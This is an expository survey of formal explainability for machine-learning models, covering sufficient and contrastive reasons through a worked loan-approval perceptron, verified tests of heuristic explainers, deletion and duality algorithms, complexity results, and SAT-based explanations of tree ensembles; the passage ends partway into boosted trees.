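# Rigor, Cost and Scale in Explaining Machine-Learning Decisions

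## What it means to explain one decision rigorously

Banks, hospitals and courts use machine-learning models to assess loan applications, read scans and estimate the risk of reoffending, and the people affected often want to know the reasons for a decision. Most explanation tools estimate which facts mattered. In formal explainability, a branch of computer science, an explanation is a claim about the model that is either true or false, and it comes with a proof that it is true. For example, the claim might be that two facts about a loan applicant were enough for refusal, whatever the other facts had been.

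Work of this kind began in 2018 and 2019. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) call it rigorous in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, and they regard the lack of rigor in popular tools as especially troubling when the stakes are high. But "rigorous" can refer to different guarantees, because proofs take more computation as models grow, and researchers often reduce the computation by proving something slightly different. To see what each of these changes gives up, we need exact definitions and an example small enough to check by hand.

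### Models, features and a small lender

Here, a model is a function f that takes an input x, a list of values, and returns a class such as "approve" or "refuse". Each entry in the list is a feature, such as an applicant's income or one pixel of an image. The model has already been trained when someone asks for an explanation, so f stays fixed.

Decision trees, tree ensembles and neural networks come up repeatedly, and *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) defines all three formally. A decision tree tests one feature at each branching point and has a class at each leaf, so every input follows a single path to its class. A tree ensemble combines many trees. A random forest predicts the class chosen by the majority of its trees, while a boosted ensemble, such as one built with the XGBoost library, sums its trees' numerical scores for each class and predicts the class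 with the highest total. A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the previous layer's outputs by learned weights, adds the products and a constant, and applies a fixed function, commonly the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero.

The simplest network has no layers between input and output. It computes one weighted sum and compares it with a threshold. Computer scientists call this a perceptron, and the lender in the running example uses one. It looks at four yes-or-no facts: adequate income (I), a clean payment history (H), low debt (D) and long employment (L), each 1 if true and 0 if not. It approves a loan if

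> 3I + 2H + 2D + L ≥ 5.

Applicant A has low debt and long employment but neither adequate income nor a clean history, and scores 3. Applicant B has none of the four and scores 0. The lender refuses both. Only 16 different applicants are possible, so anyone can test a claim about this model by checking them all. With 40 yes-or-no features, there would be more than a trillion possible applicants.

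### Sufficient and contrastive reasons

A sufficient reason is a set S of features that, held at their actual values, fixes the decision whatever values the others take. Write x for the actual input and z for any alternative one. The condition is

> f(x on S, z elsewhere) = f(x), for every input z.

For applicant A, the set S = {I, H} is a sufficient reason. Both features are 0, so the other two can add at most 2 + 1 = 3 points, and the refusal stands. Income alone is not enough, because an applicant with inadequate income and everything else in order scores exactly 5 and gets the loan. Payment history alone is not enough either, and adding A's debt and employment to one of them does not help, since both already count in A's favor. So {I, H} is A's only subset-minimal sufficient reason, meaning the only one from which no feature can be dropped. Many papers call a subset-minimal sufficient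 reason an "abductive explanation", and some call it a "prime implicant explanation", as Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) note in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*.

A contrastive reason is a set of features that can be changed so that the decision changes:

> f(z on S, x elsewhere) ≠ f(x), for at least one input z.

With adequate income A would have scored 6, and with a clean history 5. Either change would have brought approval, so {I} and {H} are A's minimal contrastive reasons. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) matched the two definitions to the two questions in its title and proved a link between them. Every subset-minimal sufficient reason is a minimal set that shares at least one feature with every contrastive reason, and the same holds with the two kinds exchanged. The idea is that if a set of fixed features includes none of the features in some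 contrastive reason, those features are all free to change, and changing them flips the decision. In A's case, the only minimal set that shares a feature with both {I} and {H} is {I, H}. Because of this link, a program that has found all the reasons of one kind can derive the other kind from them.

The words "at least one" make the second formula a weak condition. If income were an amount of money rather than a yes-or-no fact, {I} would be a contrastive reason as long as some income, however high, led to approval. Ignatiev and colleagues therefore define a stricter object, the conjunctive counterfactual explanation, which gives the new values and lists what must stay the same to guarantee the new decision. For applicant A, adequate income guarantees approval as long as debt stays low, whatever happens to history and employment. A clean history guarantees it only if A keeps both the low debt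 and the long employment. Approval through a clean history is therefore more fragile, a difference that the plain contrastive reasons {I} and {H} do not show.

Applicant B has more than one sufficient reason. The four weights add up to 8, and the free features must total less than 5 points, so the fixed features must total at least 4. Four pairs of features reach that total, and both features in each pair are needed to reach it.

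| Applicant | I, H, D, L | Score | Subset-minimal sufficient reasons for refusal | Subset-minimal contrastive reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 3 | {I, H} | {I}; {H} |
| B | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | {I, H}; {I, D}; {I, L}; {H, D} | {I, H}; {I, D}; {H, D, L} |

Each of B's four sufficient reasons is a correct, proven explanation, and one of them does not mention income. A lender that reports only one reason is therefore choosing which correct explanation to give.

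A contrastive reason is subset-minimal if no feature can be dropped from it, and smallest if no other contrastive reason has fewer features. For B, {H, D, L} is subset-minimal but not smallest, because {I, H} has only two features. The same distinction applies to sufficient reasons. Bassan and colleagues give the rule "x1, or else both x2 and x3", applied to an input where all three hold. Both {x1} and {x2, x3} are subset-minimal, but only {x1} is smallest.

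All of these reasons are local, meaning that each concerns one decision. For a global sufficient reason, fixing the features in S must settle the outcome for every applicant. For the lender, only the full set {I, H, D, L} qualifies, because each feature can change the outcome for some applicant. Even long employment, worth a single point, decides the case of an applicant with a clean history, low debt and inadequate income. Bassan and colleagues observe that strict global sufficient reasons often include nearly every feature. Global contrastive reasons can be small. For the lender, {I, H} is one, because setting income and history both to 1 gets any applicant approved and setting both to 0 gets any applicant refused.

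### Heuristic explanations under test

Most explanations that people receive are heuristic, which means they may be right, but the methods that produce them don't prove it. Saliency maps, LIME, SHAP and Anchors are four such methods. A saliency map colors the pixels that seem to have influenced an image classifier. LIME fits a simple model to the original model's decisions on nearby inputs and reports the simple model's weights. SHAP assigns each feature a score based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit. Anchors looks for a rule of the form "whenever these features have these values, the model nearly always decides the same way" and estimates by sampling how often the rule holds.

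An anchor has the same form as a sufficient reason, so a program can check whether it is one. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, did this for boosted trees. In their smallest example, a model that classifies animals labels a pit viper as a reptile. Anchors explained this with four facts: no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins. But all four also hold for a toad in the same dataset, which the model labels as an amphibian. A sufficient reason that their program verified has six facts, including a tail and no legs.

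They then ran the test on five public datasets, checking whether any possible input contradicts each explanation. The check refuted 99.7 percent of the anchors on German credit data, 99.4 percent on records of released prisoners, and 84.4 percent on the COMPAS data about criminal defendants. LIME's explanations were refuted somewhat less often on these three datasets, at 85.3, 94.1 and 71.9 percent, but the experimenters had given LIME the number of features in a correct reason. Data from the Lending Club website were the exception, with only 3 percent of anchors refuted. The test is harsh because a single contradicting input, even an absurd one, is enough to refute an explanation, and Anchors is not designed to guarantee that its rules hold without exception.

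Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, applied a less strict test to neural networks that classify images. A set of pixels had to guarantee the decision only for images within a bounded distance of the original. Anchors still passed for only 25 percent of handwritten digits, 17 percent of traffic signs and 3 percent of the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 collection. The researchers' own verified reasons always passed, by construction, but took about two minutes per digit, compared with half a second for Anchors, and nearly three hours per traffic sign. Heuristics are not always faster, however. SIS, another sampling method in the comparison, took more than five minutes per digit and passed for 22 percent.

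Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, count an explanation as informative if it rules out some pattern of decisions on other inputs that the decision alone left open. They prove that, for decision trees of unlimited depth, a rule that always holds is informative but a rule that holds 99 percent of the time is not, because a deep enough tree can give any answers on a finite sample of other inputs and still match the 99 percent. If the depth is limited, the imperfect rule becomes informative too. The criterion is strict, since an explanation that only makes some decisions unlikely does not count as informative. Someone content with good odds therefore loses less than the theorem suggests, but someone who wants to be sure how the model would treat a particular other applicant can't rely on the 99 percent rule unless something limits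 the model's complexity.

### The four parts of a guarantee

The claim that inadequate income alone explains applicant A's refusal is false, with exactly one counterexample among the 16 possible applicants. That applicant has inadequate income but is satisfactory in every other respect, scores 5 and gets the loan. Several small changes to the claim would stop this applicant from being a counterexample, and the explanation given to A could be worded the same way in each case.

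The claim can be about what usually happens instead of what always happens. If we hold income at 0 and set each of the other features by a fair coin toss, the lender refuses in seven cases out of eight. {I} is therefore a δ-sufficient reason, one that fixes the decision with probability at least δ, for any δ up to 0.875. This probability depends on the fair-coin assumption and would be lower in a population where clean histories and low debts are common.

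Alternatively, the guarantee can stay absolute but cover fewer inputs. The set of alternative inputs over which a guarantee holds is its perturbation domain. For images, researchers usually take all inputs z within a distance ε of the actual input x (‖z − x‖ ≤ ε). For the lender, a comparable restriction would be to allow at most one changed fact. No single change lifts applicant B's score above 3, so under this restriction the empty set is already sufficient. The resulting explanation is correct but useless to B, because it gives no reason for the refusal.

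Background knowledge also shrinks the domain. If nobody with inadequate income could have a clean history, low debts and long employment all at once, the troublesome applicant could not exist and {I} would be a full sufficient reason for A. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) reports this effect in real data, where background knowledge rules out some of the counterexamples that refute heuristic explanations. Létoffé and colleagues also consider reasons that need to hold only on a finite sample, such as the training data. Checking such a reason is fast even for a complex model, because the program only goes through the rows. But a sample may lack the troublesome applicant only because no such person has applied yet, and the guarantee no longer holds once one does.

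A sufficient reason can be correct but too large to be useful. The set of all features is always sufficient, for example, so a proof is valuable mostly for the features it lets us leave out. On the German credit data, which has 21 features, the anchors in the 2019 tests averaged 2.2 features. Repairing them into subset-minimal sufficient reasons raised the average to 9.0, while the smallest sufficient reasons averaged 6.3. Each repair took about 8 seconds, and finding a smallest reason took 63 seconds. A program that runs out of time can still return a set that is provably sufficient but larger than necessary.

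A proof guarantees an explanation only for the model used in the proof. Suppose an analyst replaces the lender's rule with a simpler one: approve if income is adequate and either history or debt is good. The two rules agree on 15 of the 16 applicants. Under the simpler rule, {I} is a sufficient reason for A's refusal, and a program could prove it, but the real lender would approve the applicant on whom the rules differ. In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) give the same warning about earlier methods that compute formal explanations on a surrogate, a simpler model trained to imitate the original.

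Some stand-ins are built so that their explanations also hold for the original model. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues shrink a neural network by merging units that behave alike, and the reduced network returns a range of values that is certain to contain the original's output. Any set of features that is sufficient for the reduced network is also sufficient for the original. The converse does not hold, so a minimal sufficient set for the reduced network may include features that the original does not need.

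Even a proof about the right network may not hold for the program that a company runs. Computers round numbers, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect such details of the machine they run on and change their behavior accordingly. They tested these networks on verifiers, which are programs that prove a property of a model over a whole domain or find a counterexample, and the networks misled every one. Because the networks were designed to do this, the experiment is evidence that a proof can fail in this way, but not that this happens often with ordinary models.

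### How hard is hard?

The amount of computation each guarantee requires depends on the type of model. Researchers describe it using complexity theory, which measures how the work grows with the size of the problem in the worst case. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) applied complexity theory systematically to questions about explanations.

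An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps stays below some fixed power of the input's size, such as its square or cube. Theorists consider a problem tractable if an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time. Running a model once to get its decision takes polynomial time.

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a proposed "yes" can be checked in polynomial time. "Can a change to at most three features reverse this decision?" is in NP because anyone given such a change can run the model to confirm that the decision reverses. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as everything in NP. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem, and most researchers believe none exists. When the question is whether a given set of features is sufficient, a "no" can be checked quickly instead, using a single counterexample.

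Σ2P (read "sigma-two-P") is the class of problems that would be in NP if NP questions could be answered instantly. One example is deciding whether there is a sufficient reason with at most three features, meaning a set of features that keeps the decision the same for every way of filling in the rest. Checking one proposed set can already be as hard as an NP problem, so a solver searching for such a set may face one hard problem inside another. This is why finding a smallest reason takes more computation than finding a subset-minimal one.

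Counting problems, which belong to the class #P ("sharp-P"), involve finding how many solutions exist instead of whether one exists. An example is finding how many of the eight applicants with inadequate income the lender approves. The answer is one, which gave the probability of seven in eight above. Exact probabilities generally require counts of this kind, and theorists believe that the hardest counting problems are even harder than those in Σ2P.

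All these labels describe the worst case for a given type of model. A particular model may be far easier to analyze, and solvers exploit that. For tree ensembles in general, there is no known polynomial-time method for checking whether a heuristic explanation is a true sufficient reason. In the 2019 tests on boosted trees, however, this check took between 0.05 and 1.33 seconds on average, depending on the dataset.

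## How sufficient reasons are found, and why the cost grows

The set of all features is always a sufficient reason, so a program can start with it and try to shrink it. The standard method, the deletion algorithm, goes through the features one at a time. It frees each feature, letting it take any value in the perturbation domain, and runs a verifier to check whether the decision can now change. If the verifier proves that it can't, the feature stays free. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the algorithm fixes the feature at its actual value again. The features still fixed at the end form the explanation. The algorithm therefore makes m verifier queries for a model with m features.

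Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, point out that existing robustness tools can answer these queries. These tools look for adversarial examples, which are inputs close to a given one that the model classifies differently. Any such tool can serve as the verifier if it lets the user fix chosen features, reports only genuine counterexamples, and always finds one if one exists.

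A single pass is enough because freeing more features never removes a counterexample. A feature that the algorithm had to keep at an earlier query is still necessary at the end, when at least as many others are free. Freeing any feature in the final set would therefore let the decision change, so the set is subset-minimal. This argument works only for absolute guarantees, since freeing a feature can raise or lower the probability that the decision stays the same.

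### The order decides the answer

Applicant B scores 0, so the refusal holds as long as the free features can add at most 4 points. Here is the deletion algorithm on B's case in two different orders:

| Query | Order I, H, D, L | Order L, D, H, I |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Free I: up to 3 points, refusal holds | Free L: up to 1 point, refusal holds |
| 2 | Free H too: up to 5, so keep H | Free D too: up to 3, refusal holds |
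| 3 | Free D with I: up to 5, so keep D | Free H too: up to 5, so keep H |
| 4 | Free L with I: up to 4, refusal holds | Free I with L and D: up to 6, so keep I |
| Result | {H, D} | {I, H} |

Both results are correct and subset-minimal. Of the 24 possible orders, eight lead to {H, D}, six to {I, L}, and five each to {I, H} and {I, D}. The most common result is the only one that leaves out income, the feature with the largest weight. Income is likely to be left out if it is tested early, because changing it alone can't reverse the refusal.

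All of B's reasons have two features, but in larger models the order in which the algorithm tries to free features also affects the size of the reason it finds. *VeriX* (2022), which explains image classifiers, ranks pixels by how much changing each one affects the network's output, then tries to free the least influential ones first. In a comparison with 100 random orders for each image, the ranked order almost always gave a smaller explanation.

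Wu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, improved the ranking by computing, for each pixel, a lower bound on the predicted class's score when only that pixel varies within the allowed distance. Pixels that can lower the score only a little come first. On one traffic-sign network, this reduced the average explanation from 569 pixels to 356. A ranking still isn't guaranteed to lead to the smallest reason, and Boumazouza and colleagues consider the whole approach circular, because a good order requires knowing which features matter, which is what the explanation is supposed to find out.

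### Testing several features together

The basic algorithm needs 1,024 queries for a small color photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, one for each pixel. Running them all at once on separate processors and freeing every pixel that passes its own test can fail, because freeing two features together can change the decision even when freeing either one alone does not. Applicant B is still refused if only income or only payment history is freed, but freeing both allows a score of 5, which brings approval. Each of B's four features passes its own test, so this shortcut would free all of them and return the empty set as the reason for the refusal.

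It is safe, however, to keep features based on separate tests. If changing one feature alone reverses the decision, that feature belongs to every sufficient reason. Changing either income or payment history alone reverses the decision for applicant A, so two independent tests are enough to show that A's explanation must contain both.

To free a group of features safely, a program has to test the group as a whole. Boumazouza and colleagues compute an upper limit on how far each feature could push the output toward another class, then add up the limits. If the total is too small to change the decision, the program can free the whole group. For the lender, the limits are the weights, so income and employment total 4 points, which is too few to change B's refusal. For a neural network, the limits are usually overestimates, so the test may reject a group that is safe to free, but it never accepts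 an unsafe one.

A verifier can also test groups of features directly. Wu and colleagues split the ordered list of features in half and query the first half as a batch. If the whole batch can be freed, one query is enough for all its features. If not, the program splits the batch again and continues down to single features. The result is the same as deleting features one at a time in the same order.

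The number of queries saved depends on how many features matter. If only one of 1,024 pixels matters, this search takes between 20 and 29 queries. If every pixel matters, each failed batch wastes a query, and the total is about one and a half queries per pixel. Batching also adds a query for Applicant B. In the order I, H, D, L, the batch test of {I, H} fails, so the program then tests all four features separately, making five queries instead of four.

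QuickXplain, an algorithm that Ulrich Junker published in 2004 for finding conflicts among constraints, is more flexible about the order. In the version that Wu and colleagues use, it tests the second half of the list as soon as the first half fails. For B, it finds that {I, H} can't go free but {D, L} can. It then tries adding income and history to the free features, one at a time. Both attempts fail, so the result is {I, H} after four queries, whereas the binary search returned {H, D} from the same list. The number of queries ranges from ⌊log₂ m⌋ + 1, if all m features can go free, to 2(m − 1), if none can. For 1,024 pixels, the range is 11 to 2,046.

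On the traffic-sign network, QuickXplain reduced the average explanation from 569 to 506 pixels with the older ranking. With the improved ranking, the difference between QuickXplain and binary search shrank to half a pixel, because the better order had already achieved nearly all of the reduction that QuickXplain could offer.

*Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*, a survey by Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues, describes another search that looks directly for the features to keep. The program fixes features from the start of the list and uses binary search to find the point at which the fixed ones become sufficient. The feature at that point belongs in the explanation, all the features after it can vary, and the search starts again on the remaining features. If no reason has more than k of the m features, the number of queries grows as k log m. With 1,024 pixels, a ten-pixel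 reason takes roughly 100 queries, but a 200-pixel reason takes about 2,000, nearly twice as many as testing every pixel separately. Wu and colleagues note that in published experiments with one such method, the number of queries always exceeded the number of features.

This kind of search can make good use of parallel processors. In *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (2024), the SwiftCXp algorithm divides the list into chunks, runs queries on them at the same time, then narrows the search to a chunk that contains a feature to keep. It uses the answers to decide where to search next, so it avoids the mistake of freeing features based on separate tests.

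De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, use batches only at the start. Their ranking puts the features most likely to be irrelevant first, so large batches tend to succeed early. After the first failure on a single feature, their program tests the rest one at a time, because they found that further batches rarely succeed. Batches don't save queries when a model has few features. Huang and Marques-Silva chose the basic algorithm for aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs, because QuickXplain would have needed more than five queries.

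### Using one kind of reason to find the other

Every failed query produces a counterexample, and the features it changes form a contrastive reason, though not necessarily a minimal one. A program can shrink this reason by running the deletion algorithm in reverse. The program starts with all the features free, fixes them one at a time, and leaves a feature fixed if the decision can still change. For B, the order I, H, D, L gives {H, D, L}, and the order L, D, H, I gives {I, H}.

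Contrastive reasons save queries because every sufficient reason must share a feature with each of them. Suppose a program has already found that {I, H} and {I, D} are contrastive reasons for B. Once it has freed income, it must keep both history and debt, so it can skip the queries for those two features.

Conversely, any set that shares a feature with every contrastive reason is sufficient. If it weren't, some counterexample would leave every feature in the set unchanged. The features that did change would contain a contrastive reason that shares no feature with the set, which contradicts the assumption. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* derived this duality from Raymond Reiter's work in the 1980s on diagnosing faults, where a repair must touch every conflict in a system. Huang and Marques-Silva proved that the duality still holds when the perturbation domain covers only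 inputs within a fixed distance.

Duality gives a method for finding a smallest reason, which the deletion algorithm can't promise. The program keeps a list of known contrastive reasons, proposes the smallest set that shares a feature with each of them, and checks whether that set is sufficient. For applicant B, the search could go like this:

1. The list is empty, so the program proposes the empty set. With everything free the score can reach 8, and the counterexample shrinks to the contrastive reason {I, H}.
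2. It proposes {I}. The other three features can still add 5 points, which gives {H, D, L}.
3. It proposes {H}, which appears in both reasons on the list. Income and debt can still add 5 points, which gives {I, D}.
4. No single feature appears in all three reasons, so it proposes a pair, {I, H}. The free features can add only 3 points, and the refusal holds.

The result is a smallest reason because no single feature could have satisfied the list. The program never needed to find B's other sufficient reasons, which matters because there can be a great many. Suppose a lender asks 20 yes-or-no questions of equal weight and approves anyone with at least ten good answers. An applicant with no good answers is denied, and that denial has 167,960 subset-minimal sufficient reasons, one for every choice of 11 questions.

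However, each proposal requires the program to find the smallest set that shares a feature with every item on a list. This problem is itself NP-hard, and the program has to solve it again whenever the list grows.

### What one query costs

The total computation is the number of queries multiplied by the average computation per query. Better search methods reduce the number of queries, but with neural networks most of the difficulty is in answering each one.

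To test whether the lender's model would still refuse B with some features free, a program sets each free feature to the value most favorable to approval and adds up the weights. In a neural network, however, changing a feature may raise one unit's value and lower another's, so it may not be obvious which value is most likely to change the decision.

Verifiers handle this by considering cases. Fixing the sign of every ReLU unit's input determines which units output zero, which would reduce the network to weighted sums and make the query easy. Branch-and-bound tries to avoid checking every combination of signs. It first computes bounds on the output over the whole set of allowed inputs. If the bounds show that the predicted class always has the highest score, the proof is complete. Otherwise, the verifier picks a unit whose input could still have either sign, splits the problem into a positive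 and a negative case, and computes tighter bounds for each. It also searches for counterexamples and stops if it finds one.

A network with one input and two units shows the effect. The input z lies between −1 and 1, and the units are a = ReLU(z) and b = ReLU(−z). Suppose the decision stands as long as the margin, 1.5 − a − b, is positive. Each unit can reach 1, so bounding them separately gives a minimum margin of 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, which is too low to prove that the decision stands. But the units can't both reach 1 for the same z, and a single split at z = 0 is enough to complete the proof. If z is positive or zero, b is 0 and the margin is at least 0.5. If z is negative, a is 0 and the margin is again at least 0.5.

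In this example, the split settled both units at once. In the worst case, no split settles any other unit, and k undecided units lead to 2^k cases, or 1,048,576 for twenty units. Freeing features enlarges the set of possible inputs, which leaves more signs undecided. Queries therefore tend to take more computation as the deletion algorithm frees more features.

A query can also have several parts. To show that an image is still classified as a "2", a verifier has to rule out each of the nine other digits. Wu and colleagues start with the digits that score highest after "2", because those are the most likely to produce a counterexample, and a single counterexample settles the query.

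Successive queries usually differ by only one free feature, so De Palma and colleagues reuse earlier work. Their verifier saves the cases at which the previous search stopped and starts the next search from them. In one example, the search on a network trained on breast cancer data ended with three cases: the first unit positive, the first negative and the second positive, and both negative. These cases still cover every possibility after another feature is freed, but the verifier must recompute the bounds. The researchers limit the number of saved cases because starting from a very long list can take longer than starting afresh.

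### Hardness by model and task

Complexity theory shows which parts of this computation a better algorithm could avoid. The table combines results that Barceló and colleagues proved for models with yes-or-no inputs and results that Bassan and colleagues summarize. It also uses the class coNP, which contains the questions for which a "no" is easy to check. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Strictly, the "complete" labels apply only to yes-or-no versions of the tasks, such as whether there is a reason with at most k features.

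| Task | Perceptron | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check whether a set is sufficient | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Find a subset-minimal sufficient reason | polynomial | polynomial | NP-hard |
| Find a smallest sufficient reason | polynomial | NP-complete | Σ2P-complete |
| Find a smallest contrastive reason | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |

Bassan and colleagues report that later work found similar hardness for tree ensembles as for neural networks.

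Every task is easy for a perceptron because its features contribute separately to one sum. To find a smallest sufficient reason, a program ranks the features by how much each supports the decision, then fixes them in that order until the remaining features cannot change the decision. For B, it fixes income and then history. Deleting features in the order L, D, H, I also produced {I, H} because that order is the same ranking in reverse.

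For a decision tree, checking whether a set of features is sufficient is simple. The program removes every branch that conflicts with the fixed values and looks at the leaves it can still reach. The set is sufficient if all of these leaves have the same class. The deletion algorithm repeats this check once per feature, so it also runs in polynomial time. Finding a smallest contrastive reason takes one pass from the leaves to the root, recording at each branching point the fewest changes that lead to a leaf of another class.

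Finding a smallest sufficient reason for a decision tree is hard because there are so many combinations of features to choose from, even though each one is easy to check. Deletion may produce a combination that is larger than necessary. For example, if the rule is "x1, or all of x2 to x100" and all 100 features are true of the input, a program that frees x1 first must keep the other 99, although x1 alone would have been enough.

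Barceló and colleagues prove that no choice of order can avoid this difficulty in general, unless NP-hard problems have fast solutions. They start from a known NP-hard problem. Given a network of points joined by one-way arrows that never form a loop, the task is to choose as few points as possible so that every other point has an arrow coming from a chosen one. They show how to turn any such network into a decision tree with one feature per point. Fixing a set of features guarantees the tree's decision exactly when every other point has an arrow coming from one of the corresponding points. A fast method for finding smallest reasons would therefore solve the network problem quickly too.

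Neural networks are harder to explain because they can compute any logical formula. For inputs of 0 and 1, ReLU(1 − x) computes "not x", and ReLU(x + y − 1) computes "x and y". Combining such units produces every other logical operation. For a network built from a formula, the empty set is sufficient exactly when the formula has the same value for all inputs, and checking this is coNP-complete. Finding a subset-minimal reason is no easier, since the answer is the empty set exactly when the decision never changes.

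For smallest contrastive reasons, Barceló and colleagues use another graph puzzle, in which one must choose at most k points so that every line touches at least one of them. They build a network that outputs 1 exactly when the points whose inputs are 1 touch every line. When all inputs are 0, the output is 0, and the smallest change to the inputs that reverses it gives the smallest solution to the puzzle.

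Finding a smallest sufficient reason for a neural network involves both difficulties, since there are many candidate sets and each is hard to check. Barceló and colleagues prove Σ2P-completeness using a problem about logical formulas with the same two-part structure. It asks whether at most k conditions from a given list are enough to make a formula true whatever values the other variables take.

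The proof has to stop the explanation from using variables outside the list. It replaces each outside variable with k + 1 copies and builds a larger formula that is true only if k + 1 versions of the original are all true, each with its own copies. An explanation with k features can't fix copies in every version, so fixing them doesn't help.

### From worst cases to ordinary models

The results in the table rule out a method that finds formal explanations quickly for every neural network, assuming that NP-hard problems have no fast solutions. They do not show that such explanations are impractical for the networks people use, because the proofs rely on networks built to encode logical puzzles rather than networks trained to read scans or assess loans. Barceló and colleagues list their reliance on worst cases as a limitation, and suggest looking for properties that better predict how hard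 a model is to explain in practice.

One such property is how many units stay undecided over the perturbation domain. The collision-avoidance networks that Huang and Marques-Silva explained have 300 ReLU units each. A query would involve 2^300 combinations of signs in the worst case, yet they computed explanations. Earlier methods, which allowed free features to take any value, had handled only a few tens of units. Part of the progress came from better verifiers and part from a weaker guarantee, since the new explanations cover only inputs close to the original. When they doubled the allowed distance from the original, the computations took longer.

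Finding sufficient reasons can still be impractical for much larger networks. De Palma and colleagues gave a verifier 60 seconds per query on image networks with about 230,000 ReLU units. With the standard procedure, the verifier found no counterexamples in several hours per image.

If the verifier runs out of time on a query, the deletion algorithm keeps the feature, just as it would if there were a counterexample. The final set is therefore still sufficient, as Huang and Marques-Silva prove, but it may not be minimal. In an illustration by De Palma and colleagues, a network with nine features produced the reason {x6, x7, x9}. The verifier had found a counterexample only for x6 and had run out of time on x7 and x9. The three features guarantee the decision, but x7 or x9 might be unnecessary. Someone who sees only the list can't tell which features are needed and which the verifier failed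 to settle.

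## Tree ensembles: where exact explanations are often affordable

Solvers need only a few seconds to explain many of the tree ensembles trained on ordinary tabular data, even though tree ensembles are about as hard to explain as neural networks in the worst case.

For a single decision tree, a program only has to check whether the free features can lead to a leaf with a different class. An ensemble's decision can stay the same when some of its trees change their votes, so a counterexample has to change enough votes at once. Because the trees often test the same features, a change that switches one tree's vote may prevent another's from switching, so the program has to consider the trees together.

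### A majority vote of three trees

Izza and Marques-Silva (2021), in *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT*, use a small random forest that predicts heart disease from blocked arteries, blood circulation, chest pain and weight. Its three trees work as follows:

- Tree 1 votes yes if the patient has both blocked arteries and chest pain.
- Tree 2 votes yes if circulation is poor and weight is above 75.
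- Tree 3 looks at circulation first. If it is good, the tree votes yes for blocked arteries. If it is poor, the tree votes yes for chest pain.

The first patient has blocked arteries, poor circulation, chest pain and a weight of 70. Trees 1 and 3 vote yes, so the forest predicts disease. Blocked arteries and chest pain are enough for this prediction, because they make tree 1 vote yes and make tree 3 vote yes whether circulation is good or poor. Both features are needed, because trees 1 and 2 would vote no if the arteries were clear, and all three trees would vote no without chest pain.

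A second patient has blocked arteries, poor circulation, no chest pain and a weight of 90. Only tree 2 votes yes, so the forest predicts no disease. The absence of chest pain is a sufficient reason by itself, but checking each tree separately would miss this. Without chest pain, tree 1 must vote no, while trees 2 and 3 can each still vote yes. They can't both vote yes for the same patient, however, because tree 2 then needs poor circulation and tree 3 needs good circulation. At least two trees therefore vote no, whatever the patient's other features.

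Izza and Marques-Silva prove that such interactions can make a forest hard to explain even if every tree is tiny. Checking whether every possible case satisfies at least one of n conditions, such as "a and b, but not c", is coNP-complete. We can turn this problem into a forest by building one small tree for each condition, which votes yes if the condition holds, and adding n − 1 trees that always vote yes. The forest has 2n − 1 trees, so a single satisfied condition gives yes a majority. A fast method for checking sufficient reasons would therefore solve the original problem too. Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Explanations for Tree Ensembles*, extend the hardness result to boosted trees and to forests with weighted votes.

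### Turning a forest into a formula

A SAT solver takes a logical formula with yes-or-no variables and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist. To check a sufficient reason, Izza and Marques-Silva write a formula that describes a counterexample. Each path through a tree becomes a rule, such as "if arteries are blocked and there is chest pain, tree 1 votes yes". Another constraint requires at least two of the three trees to vote no. The formula also sets each fixed feature to the patient's actual value.

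For the first patient, fixing blocked arteries and chest pain forces two yes votes, and the solver proves that no counterexample exists. If only chest pain is fixed, the solver can return a counterexample: a patient with clear arteries, poor circulation and a weight of 70. The deletion algorithm repeats this check for each feature. In logic, this task is called finding a minimal unsatisfiable subset, and existing programs for it can produce subset-minimal reasons.

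The forest compares weight only with 75, so the formula replaces the exact weight with one variable that records which side of the threshold a patient is on. In general, a feature with k different thresholds across the whole forest has k + 1 intervals. Because the trees treat all values in an interval alike, a logical formula can cover infinitely many possible weights or incomes.

Izza and Marques-Silva tested the method on 32 datasets, using forests of 100 trees with depths from 3 to 8. On an ordinary laptop, the average time per explanation was under one second for all but three datasets. The slower cases had many classes. On a dataset of handwritten digits with 64 features and ten classes, explanations took 2.8 seconds on average and 14.6 seconds at most. For a forest with more than 44,000 nodes that classifies the 26 letters of the alphabet, the average was 1.6 seconds. The exact method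 was faster on 96 percent of the inputs than Anchors, which does not prove that its explanations are correct.

These forests used plain majority voting, as in the original random forest algorithm. The popular scikit-learn library instead averages the trees' class probabilities, so the researchers had to modify it. The 2026 encoding by Izza and colleagues also covers forests that average probabilities.

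### Boosted trees and weighted formulas

Boosted trees add up scores, and a sum of scores is harder to express in pure logic than a count of votes. The 2019 tests on boosted trees used an SMT solver, which combines logic with arithmetic. *Using MaxSAT for Efficient Explanations of Tree Ensembles* (Ignatiev, Izza and colleagues, 2022) instead turned the comparison of scores into an optimization problem.

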